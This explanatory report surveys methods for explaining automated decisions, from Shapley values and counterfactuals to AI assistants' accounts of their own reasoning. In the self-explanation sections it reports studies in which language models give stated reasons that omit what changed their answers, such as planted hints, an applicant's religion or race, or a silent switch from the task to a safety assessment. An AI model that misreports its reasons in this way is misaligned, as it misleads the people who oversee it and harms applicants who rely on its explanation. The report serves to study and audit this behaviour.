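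For the two Black students in the sample, the resulting explanations listed a higher exam score and being white as the changes needed for a different prediction. The explanations for the three white students mentioned only the exam score, although the same model had produced all five predictions. A counterfactual that changes someone's race is evidence that the model treated them differently because of race, but the paper notes that the absence of such a change isn't evidence that race was irrelevant.

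Counterfactuals have a clear advantage over feature attributions because a deployer can check one by running the altered application through the model. If the decision changes, the explanation is true of that model.

### Two models with the same Shapley values

An attribution can be correct and still mislead. Suppose a lender considers only whether an applicant has large debts and whether they have missed a payment. Model A refuses only applicants with both problems, while Model B refuses anyone with either.

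| Applicant's record | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Large debts and a missed payment | Refused | Refused |
| Large debts only | Accepted | Refused |
| Missed payment only | Accepted | Refused |
| Neither | Accepted | Accepted |

Take an applicant with both facts, and let the baseline be someone with neither. Count a refusal as 1 and an acceptance as 0.

In model A, adding the debts first changes nothing, and then adding the missed payment causes the refusal. In the opposite order, adding the debts causes it. Each fact contributes 0 in one order and 1 in the other, so its average contribution is 0.5.

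In model B, whichever fact comes first causes the refusal, and the other adds nothing. Each fact contributes 1 in one order and 0 in the other, so its average is again 0.5.

The applicant would receive the same explanation from both models. Showing that the missed payment was a bank error would reverse model A's refusal, but with model B the applicant would also have to deal with the debts. The public housing rules discussed earlier mostly work like model B.

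LIME distinguishes the models only with the right settings. If it uses only the real application and the variants that lack one fact, it gives each fact a weight of 1 in model A and 0 in model B. If it weights all four combinations equally, it gives each fact 0.5 in both models, as SHAP does. A counterfactual distinguishes the models directly, because reversing the decision takes one change in model A and two in model B.

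### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods, and 21 of them had often seen different methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One described a refused loan where a bankruptcy was a reason for the refusal according to one method and a reason against it according to another.

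The researchers then compared six attribution methods. One test used a neural network trained on records from COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods ranked features in broadly opposite orders for several defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on a set of German credit applications, which had more features. The researchers also asked data scientists to choose between conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, the data scientists relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know how to choose.

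Explanation methods can conflict without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things. Some measure how a tiny change in a feature would affect the model's output, while SHAP measures how much the feature contributed to the difference between the output and a baseline. This is awkward when a law requires the "principal reasons" for a refusal, because an American lender's choice of method may determine which four reasons it lists.

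The methods disagreed severely on text. For a program that classified news articles, most pairs agreed on the rank of fewer than a tenth of the most important words. Developers have since adapted Shapley-based and other methods to the language models behind AI assistants. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that scores for individual words can miss words that matter only in combination, as the two facts do in model A. For example, when a model checks a claim against evidence, its answer may depend on the same name appearing in both.

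### Compared with whom?

SHAP values also depend on which comparison group is chosen as the baseline. In a model that simply adds up its inputs, the SHAP value for income is the model's weight on income multiplied by the difference between the applicant's income and the group's average. If a higher income improves the score, an income of £30,000 counts against an applicant when the group averages £40,000, but in the applicant's favour when it averages £25,000.

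The effect can be stranger in models with interactions. If the baseline for model B is instead a person with large debts and no missed payment, the model refuses that person too. There is then no difference in outcome to divide up, so both facts get a value of zero. The explanation leaves out both facts, although either one is sufficient for the model to refuse the applicant.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) tested two baselines for Integrated Gradients, a method that moves step by step from a baseline case to the real one and adds up the effects. The choice of baseline clearly affected how well the results predicted the model's behaviour. They found no way to know the right baseline in advance without detailed knowledge of the data and the model. A deployer that sends people SHAP values should at least tell them whom it compared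 them with.

### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that a better baseline can't fully solve the problem. Their theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the numbers it gives the features add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model only adds up the separate effects of its features, each feature gets the number it would get on its own.

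Imagine someone who has only the attribution and wants to know whether a slightly higher income would help or hurt the applicant. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- Income can vary around the applicant's value, and the baseline includes some incomes outside the range in question.
- The model comes from a class flexible enough to behave in any specified way within that range and to follow simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

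Call a test's guaranteed chance of recognising a model in which more income helps its specificity, and its guaranteed chance of recognising one in which more income hurts its sensitivity. Under these assumptions, any test that uses only the attribution satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin gives one half for each, which reaches this limit, so in the worst case the attribution is no better than guessing.

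The proof relies on the baseline, because completeness makes the attribution depend on the model's outputs for people quite unlike the applicant. Changing those outputs can give the attribution any desired value while leaving the model unchanged for people similar to the applicant. Every possible SHAP value for income is therefore compatible with both a model in which a higher income helps the applicant and one in which it hurts.

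This worst-case result might not hold for real models, so the researchers trained neural networks on five sets of tabular data, including credit approvals, and three sets of images. They tested whether attributions could predict the effect of raising or lowering a feature, or show whether the model was sensitive to it at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and other methods that use only inputs close to the case being explained sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not reliably. Most of the networks were small, but they were trained in the ordinary way, so the failures don't require a specially constructed model.

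*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related result for much simpler functions. A single group of correlated features is enough to make attributions to individual features fail. The paper also shows that scoring whole groups of features can avoid this failure. In model A, the debts and the missed payment would get one score together.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to learn about a model, then running it repeatedly to test for that. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs were enough to detect sensitivity to ten features over 90% of the time, with no false alarms, provided the model's output could change only at a limited rate as its inputs changed. Applicants can't run these tests themselves, though a bank or an auditor with access to the model can.

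### How much does an explanation reveal?

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) extends the criticism to counterfactuals. A user may know what kind of model made a decision and what the decision was, but many possible models fit that knowledge. The researchers call an explanation informative only if it rules out enough of these models to reduce the number of possible patterns of decisions on a random sample of other cases.

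Decision trees work through a series of yes-or-no questions. By this standard, SHAP values are informative for shallow trees, but not if the trees can be of any depth. Counterfactuals are uninformative for smooth functions in general, but are informative if there is a limit on how quickly the model's output can change.

For example, a person may learn that the bank would have approved the loan at an income of £45,000. If the model can be arbitrarily complex, they can't infer that £46,000 would also be enough. Most people would assume so, but that assumption comes from their beliefs about lending. The bank could make the explanation much more useful by guaranteeing that any higher income would also be enough if nothing else changed. Günther and colleagues recommend adding this general kind of information, about how stable a model or its explanation is.

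The weaknesses of after-the-fact explanations may be less serious for developers who are exploring data or fixing code than for people with legal interests at stake. Studies also show that a developer can build a model for which explanation tools produce innocent-looking results, so an auditor shouldn't treat a reassuring explanation as proof.

### Why a complete explanation may have to be long

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, consider a much stricter standard than any of these methods tries to meet. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program could use it to calculate the probability of every possible output, as precisely as anyone likes. They proved that the system's prediction error plus the length of such an explanation can't fall below the complexity of the task, apart from small corrections:

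$$\mathbb{E}[-\log Q(Y \mid X)] + \mathbb{E}[L\,|e_X| + 2\log(L\,|e_X| + 1)] \ge \mathbb{E}[C(Y \mid X)] + c$$

$Q(Y \mid X)$ is the probability the system assigns to the right output $Y$ for the input $X$, so the first term is the average prediction error. $|e_X|$ is the number of characters in the explanation, and $L$ converts characters into computer code. $C(Y \mid X)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces the right output from the input. The constant $c$ is the same for every system.

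An accurate system for a complex task can't have an explanation that is both short and completely faithful. A computer can reconstruct the system's predictions from a completely faithful explanation. If those predictions are good, the computer needs only a little extra information to pick out the right output. The explanation and the extra information therefore form a program that produces the output. On a complex task, even the shortest such program is long, and since the extra information is short, the explanation must be long.

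The inequality matters most for systems that write at length, such as an AI assistant that drafts a long assessment. If the only possible outputs are "accept" and "refuse", a very short program can print either one, so the inequality reveals almost nothing about a single decision. Even for long assessments, nobody can calculate $C$ in practice, so the inequality gives no actual minimum length for an explanation.

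The result doesn't rule out partial explanations, which describe only the aspects of a system's behaviour that matter for a given purpose. Suzuki and Wang recommend these, and also accept replacing the system with a simpler, less accurate one that someone can explain completely. They haven't yet studied explanations that are nearly but not completely faithful. The theorem doesn't make the CJEU's requirement impossible to meet, because the court didn't ask for a full reproduction of the system.

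### Models simple enough to read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should use models that people can read directly instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. If a post-hoc explanation matched the original model perfectly, the original would be unnecessary. An explanation that matches it 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the person reading it can't tell whether theirs is one of them.

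An explanation can also reproduce a model's results using factors the model doesn't use. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple approximation of COMPAS that used race, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Rudin objects that COMPAS may depend only on age, criminal history and other factors that are correlated with race. If so, the approximation could still describe a real pattern in the scores, but not how COMPAS calculates them.

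The usual defence of complex models is that they are more accurate. Rudin calls this a myth for data that consists of meaningful facts, such as age or number of previous offences. COMPAS uses over 130 factors, yet on data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as a model with just three rules. That model predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or
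- anyone with more than three previous offences.

In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, the organisers asked entrants to build a black-box model and explain it afterwards. Readable models did as well as the black boxes, and a team that included Cynthia Rudin won a prize with one.

Rudin also offers a reason to expect such results elsewhere. Many different models can often fit a limited set of data with nearly the same accuracy, and if there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple. This argument is plausible but not a proof, so an organisation has to look for a simple model to find out whether one exists.

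Simple models also help when people make mistakes in the data. If clerks enter 1% of the answers incorrectly, more than half of all 130-factor questionnaires will contain an error. Three facts are much easier to check. A readable rule also solves the problem of models A and B, because they differ only in the word "and" or "or", and a refusal letter can quote the rule.

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid a black box whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report the accuracy of readable alternatives. The weaker rule seems easier to enforce, since an organisation could avoid the ban by not searching hard for a readable model.

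### Replies to Rudin

Part of this dispute is factual. Lundberg and Lee agree that a simple model is its own best explanation, and developed SHAP for cases where a complex model is more accurate. How common those cases are will vary between applications, so the comparison Rudin wants organisations to publish would help settle the question.

Another objection to simple models is their cost. Rudin accepts that finding a good one can require difficult computation and expert knowledge, and that many organisations lack the staff. Companies that sell predictions may also earn less if anyone can copy the model. But the organisation bears these costs, while the applicant bears most of the harm from a wrong refusal.

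*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that an explanation can be useful without copying a model's reasoning. Scientists learn from simplified models they know are false, and patients rely on doctors whose stated reasons may not match how they reached a diagnosis. The paper also cites experiments in which post-hoc explanations helped radiologists make better use of AI advice. It concludes that these explanations are one useful tool among several, but not a complete solution.

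This defence is convincing for a doctor, who can compare an explanation with the scan and overrule the system, but weaker for someone who receives a refusal letter and has no independent way to test it. Günther and colleagues cite 2026 research by Freiesleben and others that found post-hoc explanations insufficient for contesting an algorithmic decision. Günther and colleagues' own results, however, suggest that a model needn't be as simple as three rules for its explanations to be informative. Limiting its depth, or how quickly its output can change, can be enough.

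A readable model can still be unfair. The first of the three rules for predicting arrests treats young men differently from young women. Anyone can see this and object, but the rule stays in force until someone changes it.

Rudin's advice is hardest to follow when the input is free text, such as an asylum interview, because it can't be interpreted with a short list of rules. AI assistants can give reasons in their own words, but whether those reasons are true is a separate question. A deployer can still make the final decision with a readable rule and use the assistant only to extract facts or write the letter. An official would have to check the extracted facts, but anyone could follow how the rule led from those facts to a refusal.

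## Is an AI assistant's account of its own reasoning true?

An AI assistant gives reasons for its own answers when asked, whereas a scoring model needs separate software to explain its decisions. Researchers have tested whether an assistant's explanations match what produced the answer. On average, the explanations help a reader predict how the model will treat similar cases, but they can leave out factors that changed the decision, such as an applicant's gender or religion.

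### Reasoning text, summaries and later explanations

Suppose a loan officer gives an assistant an application and asks whether to approve it. Many models first write out their reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought. Each new piece of text a language model produces depends on all the text before it, so this written reasoning can influence the recommendation. The application can also influence the recommendation directly, in ways that don't appear in the written reasoning.

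The officer may not see the assistant's original reasoning text, because several leading companies hide it and show users a shorter summary, which another model may have written. A summary can leave out a doubt or make a confused argument look clear, so it may be misleading even if the full text is faithful.

If the officer then asks why the assistant recommended refusal, the assistant writes a new explanation, which can't have influenced the recommendation because it came afterwards. Depending on the product, the assistant may still have the reasoning it wrote earlier, or it may have only the application and its own answer.

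### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision that organises the document around five values. One of these is honesty and transparency, which means a model should be truthful about its knowledge, actions and uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed a new section on human oversight. He describes it as asking models to make their actions legible and flag any disagreement with the decisions people make. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic similarly asks that their reasoning reflect what really drives their behaviour.

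These documents set goals that models don't always meet. When OpenAI tested its models against an earlier version of the Spec, overall compliance was 72% for GPT-4o and between 82% and 89% for GPT-5 and later models. Those figures cover many kinds of behaviour, so they don't show how often a model's stated reasons are true. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Reuters, OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the revised Spec. A rule about honesty may also not be enough, because a model can only report influences it can detect.

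### Planting a hint

Because nobody can look up the true reasons for a language model's answer, researchers can test its explanations by introducing a reason themselves. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) used this design to test GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In some prompts, the user suggested a wrong answer. In others, the correct answer to every example question was option A. These biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias. The rest gave other reasons for the wrong answer.

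In 2025 Anthropic's study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* applied the test, with six kinds of hint, to models that write out long reasoning before they answer. When a hint had changed the answer, the reasoning text acknowledged it 25% of the time on average for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. Both rates were better than one in 426, but the reasoning text still usually left out the hint's influence.

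The test has become less useful as models have improved, because it works only when the hint changes a model's answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) call this the vanishing signal problem in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company acknowledged that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". A model that ignores crude hints may still respond to subtler features of a real application.

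### Biases that the reasoning leaves out

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, developed a way to look for influences that are already there. They used it on simulated decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. For loans, their software takes these steps:

1. A language model reads a small sample of applications and proposes factors that might matter, such as the applicant's gender or the tone of the writing.
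2. For each factor, the software creates two versions of an application, one that emphasises the factor and one that removes or reverses it.
3. The model under test decides on both versions and writes out its reasoning.
4. A statistical test checks whether one version wins approval more often, with a stricter threshold because the software tests many factors.
5. Where the decision flipped, another model checks whether the reasoning cited the factor as a justification.

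The researchers call a factor an unverbalised bias if it was cited in the reasoning for no more than 30% of the flipped cases. They use "bias" to mean any systematic effect on decisions, fair or unfair.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 considered two loan applications that were identical except for a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, and its stated reason was that the applicant's debts were too high relative to income. It approved the other on the stated grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Neither response mentioned religion. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

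The researchers tested seven models. In hiring, five favoured women without citing gender, and five favoured candidates with Black-sounding names or affiliations without citing race. Most of these effects were between 3 and 5 percentage points. In the loan task, two versions of Google's Gemma 3 approved formally written applications 3.3 and 4.4 points more often than informal ones. An applicant rejected for an informal style might therefore get an explanation that mentions only their debts. An American lender that copied such an explanation into a refusal notice could breach Regulation B.

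xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic details much more often. It brought up one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But in loan decisions, it tended to note such details and call them irrelevant. The method counts that as a mention, even though calling race irrelevant would be false if race had changed the decision. A model with few unverbalised biases may therefore still have many biases, or describe them incorrectly.

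Arcuschin and colleagues tested the method by secretly instructing a model to favour certain applicants and hide that it was doing so. The software caught 85% of these planted biases. But it can't find a factor that nobody thinks to propose, and the altered applications may also differ in unintended ways. The researchers therefore treat each result as something for an auditor to investigate, rather than proof of discrimination.

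### Changing the written reasoning

Researchers can also test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. If the model gives the same answer regardless of what the reasoning contains, the reasoning probably didn't produce the answer.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's answers depend on its written reasoning, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut the reasoning short, inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there, reworded the text, or replaced it with rows of dots. On algebra problems, the reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time.

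The dots didn't improve accuracy, and rewording the reasoning made little difference. This suggests that the benefit came from the content of the reasoning, not from extra computing time or a code hidden in the wording. On most tasks, larger models' reasoning was less faithful than that of smaller ones. One likely explanation is that a more capable model can often answer without working through the problem. If so, the written reasoning may affect the answer least in cases that are easy for the model, such as an application that resembles thousands of others.

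Even when the answer does depend on the reasoning, the model may leave out what shaped that reasoning. In the example about religion, the model's judgement about debts could have led directly to each decision, but its reasoning doesn't explain why it judged the same debts differently.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested more recent models on tasks that required them to stay faithful to a source document. When GPT-4o departed from the source, its reasoning typically discussed the document's structure and never mentioned the departure. Claude Sonnet's reasoning more often replaced the task with an assessment of safety. This looks responsible, and a reader who hasn't seen the original instruction can't tell that the model has changed the task. More encouragingly, when the reasoning explicitly favoured following the source, the models almost always did so.

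Models may have difficulty deliberately disguising their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models have little control over the reasoning they write out before answering. This helps people who monitor models for misconduct, but it is less reassuring about whether religion or writing style influenced a decision, because a model can leave out an influence without trying to hide it.

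### Do explanations predict the next answer?

Mayne and colleagues tested whether reading a model's explanation makes it easier to predict what the model will do in similar cases. It should, if the explanation reveals how the model decides.

For example, a model reads a description of a patient, predicts whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, sees the description and the answer and guesses what the first model would say about a similar patient, who might be older or have different test results. The predictor guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers then ask the first model about the similar patient and compare its answer with both guesses.

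They measured the benefit with a formula they call normalised simulatability gain (NSG):

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

$\text{Acc}_{\text{with}}$ is the share of correct predictions with the explanation, and $\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}$ is the share without it. The denominator is the largest improvement possible. A result of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means they didn't help, and a negative number means they made predictions less accurate. For one small Gemma model, accuracy rose from 70.4% to 81.2%, which is 10.8 points out of a possible 29.6, a gain of 36.5%.

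The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. The cases in each pair differed in at most two features, and both usually came from real records. Five predictor models made the guesses.

Explanations helped for all 18 models, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. Larger models had clearly better explanations in only some families:

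| Model family | Gain, from the smallest model to the largest |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 11.0%, 15.8%, 24.2%, 29.2%, 33.9%, 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 | 17.5%, 36.5%, 33.7%, 34.9% |
| GPT-5 | 32.8%, 34.3%, 34.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 26.8%, 33.8%, 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 | 30.8%, 28.4% |

Very small models explained themselves poorly, but beyond a modest level of ability, size made no consistent difference. More reasoning before the answer slightly improved Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanations and made no clear difference for GPT-5.2.

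The study also compared full reasoning text with the explanations that users see. It used the Qwen 3 models because their complete reasoning was available. The explanations led to better predictions than the raw reasoning, although they averaged 135 words and the reasoning averaged 722. This may be because the model had to name the important features in its explanation, while they were harder to find in the longer reasoning. An official who could read the hidden reasoning would therefore not necessarily get a better account of the decision.

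The gains varied widely by subject. Explanations produced a gain of 42.8% on the diabetes data but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas. For one Gemma model, explanations of moral choices made predictions much worse, with a gain of −30.4%.

Explanations misled every predictor in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases for the models the researchers list, and in about 7% for the leading ones. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, even though its stated principle would have required continuing straight.

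### How strong is the positive case?

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, are more sceptical. In this position paper from July 2026, they argue that existing faithfulness tests don't suit self-explanations, particularly tests that change the input and watch for a change in the answer. They raise three main problems:

- A language model can give different answers to exactly the same question, so a new answer may be due to chance.
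- Tiny changes can matter. Removing a comma may alter the answer, which makes it hard to say which two inputs are similar enough to compare.
- Deleting words to see whether they mattered assumes that each word contributes separately. A model may also fall back on general knowledge when the words are missing, or react to the oddness of the edited text.

These are good reasons to distrust tests that delete words or insert random ones. They weaken Mayne and colleagues' study less, because it mostly used real records and allowed two features to change together. The study also measured the effect of randomness in the models' answers. For the largest Qwen 3 model, a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached a gain of 77.8%, while the explanations achieved 35.6%. Randomness therefore accounts for some of the shortfall but not most of it. The gain also stayed similar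 when the researchers reworded the instructions in three ways, although they tried this with only one model.

The position paper doesn't directly answer this evidence, which is the best there is for self-explanations. A footnote sets aside simulatability, the kind of prediction test that Mayne and colleagues used, on the grounds that it is rooted in faithfulness and plausibility.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also object, more basically, that a model has no access to the process that generates its answers. Mayne and colleagues tested a similar claim by replacing each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The original model's explanations were better by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of gain. Part of this advantage could come from the original model having seen its own reasoning text, but the advantage also appeared in the Gemma models, which don't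 write such text. Models therefore seem to have some information about their own decisions that outsiders lack.

However, a model's own explanations are only slightly more useful than another model's. For the GPT-5 family, a model's own explanations gave a gain of 35.9%, and another model's gave 31.7%. In every family, the other model's explanations were about nine-tenths as useful. Most of the value of a self-explanation seems to come from listing considerations that any capable model would apply to the case.

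That helps reconcile the positive case with the findings on hidden bias. An explanation based on ordinary considerations will predict most decisions well, because most decisions follow from those considerations. It will fail where a model departs from them, such as by reacting to a name. A bias that changes four decisions in a hundred would hardly affect average prediction accuracy, even though it matters a great deal to the people affected.

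Another reason for caution is that explanations helped the stronger predictors less. Without explanations, the predictors too often predicted that a small change in the case would change the answer, and explanations partly corrected this error. The two strongest predictors made it less often, and explanations raised their accuracy by only about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others. Explanations might help a knowledgeable official even less, though the study didn't test people.

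The positive case shows that self-explanations contain real information about a model's behaviour, but not that any single explanation is reliable. The researchers acknowledge that an average may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating a self-explanation as an argument for a person to evaluate. In medicine, for example, a model could set out the evidence for and against each diagnosis and leave the choice to the doctor. This works when the reader can check the evidence, but it doesn't tell a refused applicant why the model refused them.

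### Asking the model what would change its answer

A deployer can also ask an assistant for a counterfactual explanation, in which the assistant changes the input as little as possible so that its answer would be different. The deployer can then submit the new version in a fresh conversation and see whether the answer changes.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten openly available models this way. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative and judged how pairs of sentences were related. Each doubling in model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. This is a clearer trend than Mayne and colleagues found, but the tasks were different and the study included no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

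The researchers also asked the model to identify its main reasons before it made the edit. The edits became smaller and agreed better with the passages that people had marked as important, but they were less likely to change the model's answer. The explanations had become more plausible but less faithful, so a deployer that improves its prompts by asking staff which explanations sound best could end up with less faithful ones.

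### Training models to disclose influences

Developers might be able to train models to give more faithful explanations. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) tried this with two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B.

Researchers added to a question either a random word or someone's opinion, such as a remark that the user's teacher believes the answer is A. They recorded whether the insertion changed the model's answer. During training, they rewarded the model when its explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer or left out one that hadn't. Without the second condition, the model could earn the reward by mentioning every insertion.

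The researchers scored the explanations by the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. A score of 1 means the explanations mentioned every insertion that had changed the answer and no others, and 0 means no relationship. Before training, scores were generally close to zero. After training, they reached 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen when the insertions were opinions, and 0.536 and 0.404 when they were random words. The improvement carried over to new sets of questions.

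In a simpler kind of training, the researchers taught the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models became fairly good at this, but they still left the insertions out of their ordinary explanations, so learning to detect an influence was not enough to make them disclose it.

Training on one kind of insertion barely helped with the other. The only notable exception was Llama, which scored 0.178 on opinions after training on random words. If a developer trains a model to report when a user's opinion influenced its answer, the developer can't assume that the model will also report when an applicant's religion did.

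The scores may also be somewhat inflated. Before training, the researchers recorded which insertions changed each model's answers. They didn't update these records afterwards, although training could change how the model answered. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model's decisions changing to match the old records. The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, which made false mentions less likely but gave readers less context.

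### What a deployer can infer

Suppose a lender's assistant recommends refusing an application, and its stated reason is that the applicant's debts are too high. The lender can treat this reason as a reasonable guess about how the assistant would handle similar applications. The lender can also check it against the file, which is enough to catch mistakes like those in Rastogi's experiment, where models listed facts as missing when they were in the profile.

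If the assistant's explanation discusses only debts, the lender can't infer that the applicant's name, religion, writing style or anything else it leaves out had no effect. Asking the assistant whether religion mattered doesn't solve the problem, because a denial would be another self-explanation. Long and careful reasoning is not much better evidence, since the case involving religion included a sensible discussion of debts on both sides.

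Testing the assistant's decisions is more reliable. The lender can lower the debts in the application and see whether the recommendation changes, then restore them and change only the name or the sentence about religion. The lender should run each version several times, because one changed answer could be due to chance. A bias of 3 or 4 percentage points only shows up across hundreds or thousands of applications, so even a clear result for one applicant is little evidence about a bias that small.

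The lender should run these tests on its own version of the assistant, with its own instructions and applications. Published results may not apply, since companies have already replaced many of the models studied.

Where the law requires the real reasons for a decision, as EU law does for automated refusals, a deployer shouldn't rely on the assistant's account of its own reasoning. The deployer would be safer using a readable rule to make the decision and the assistant only to write the letter. The applicant may still need more than an accurate letter to know what to do next.

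## Can a person who was refused act on the assistant's explanation?

The explanation given to the public housing family described at the start was true and cited the right regulation. But it mentioned only the family's assets and not its home, so the family would be refused again if it acted on the explanation.

Under the actual regulation, the family can own a home and still qualify under the ownership rule if it is offering the home for sale, according to *§ 5.618 Restriction on assistance to families based on assets* in eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal rules. But under eCFR's *§ 5.603 Definitions*, a home that the family can legally sell normally counts towards its assets, so a family that puts its home on the market might still be over the asset limit. Giving the home to a relative wouldn't help either, because the housing agency must count the value of anything the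 family gave away in the two years before it applied. The family might do better to show that the home is too small, unsafe, or so far from work or school that living there would be a hardship, since the ownership rule doesn't cover such homes. A letter that mentions only the asset limit gives the family no reason to look into these options.

### An explanation has to touch every reason

Arunkumar calls the missing property "recourse validity". An explanation has it if some change to the facts it cites could reverse the decision while the person still asks for the same thing. That last condition rules out, for example, telling a student who wants one kind of grant to apply for another.

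Let $x$ be the facts on file, $D$ the decision rules, and $\Delta$ the facts the explanation cites, leaving out any that define the request. The explanation is recourse-valid if there is some alternative set of facts $y$ such that

$$y = x \text{ outside } \Delta \quad\text{and}\quad D(y) = \text{ALLOW}$$

Here, a reason means a set of facts that is enough for a refusal whatever the other facts are, with nothing in it to spare. Arunkumar shows that, with the request held fixed, an explanation is recourse-valid exactly when it cites at least one fact from every reason $R$:

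$$\Delta \cap R \neq \emptyset \quad\text{for every } R$$

To prove this, first suppose an explanation misses a reason entirely. Even if the person changes everything the explanation cites, that reason remains and is enough for another refusal. Conversely, suppose no change to the cited facts reverses the refusal. Then the unchanged facts must be enough for a refusal, so they contain a complete reason that the explanation missed.

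Arunkumar claims no new theory here, but the result lets an organisation predict the failure from its rules before any model writes a letter. The family's two reasons have no fact in common, so a letter that gives only one of them doesn't tell the family enough to get the refusal reversed. If all the reasons share a fact, giving any one of them is enough. In the earlier lending comparison, model A refuses for a single reason made up of two facts, so changing either fact reverses the refusal, while model B refuses for two separate reasons, so the applicant must address both.

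### Twenty models and 420 refusals

Arunkumar turned seven existing sets of rules into programs small enough to check every combination of facts. Three decide eligibility for US food assistance, public housing and student aid, and four control access to computer systems. Arunkumar drew 60 refusals from each set, 30 with several reasons and 30 with one, for a total of 420.

The test covered 20 language models, from small open ones to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The larger models were tested only on refusals that had several reasons. By default, each model received the request, the refusal and the rules, and wrote two to four sentences on why the request failed. Including repeats and variations of the prompt, the models wrote 141,750 explanations. Another language model listed the facts that each explanation gave as reasons, and a program worked out whether changing them could reverse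 the refusal. When Arunkumar labelled 200 explanations by hand, 95% of the labels matched the automated verdicts.

In six of the seven rule systems, at least 95% of the refusals with several reasons were like the housing case, in that no single reason was enough. The exception was a set of access rules in which all the reasons involved the person's role.

The five commercial models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, gave recourse-valid explanations 92% to 99% of the time on refusals with several reasons. The range was 44% to 97% for mid-sized open models and 23% to 70% for small ones. Letting four open models reason before they answered raised their scores from between 40% and 77% to between 89% and 99%.

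All the groups did worse as the number of separate reasons grew:

| Separate reasons | Small open models | Open models with reasoning on | Commercial models | Facts the person must change, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 59% | 97% | 99% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 33% | 92% | 98% | 2.9 |
| 4 or more | 12% | 76% | 84% | 4.5 |

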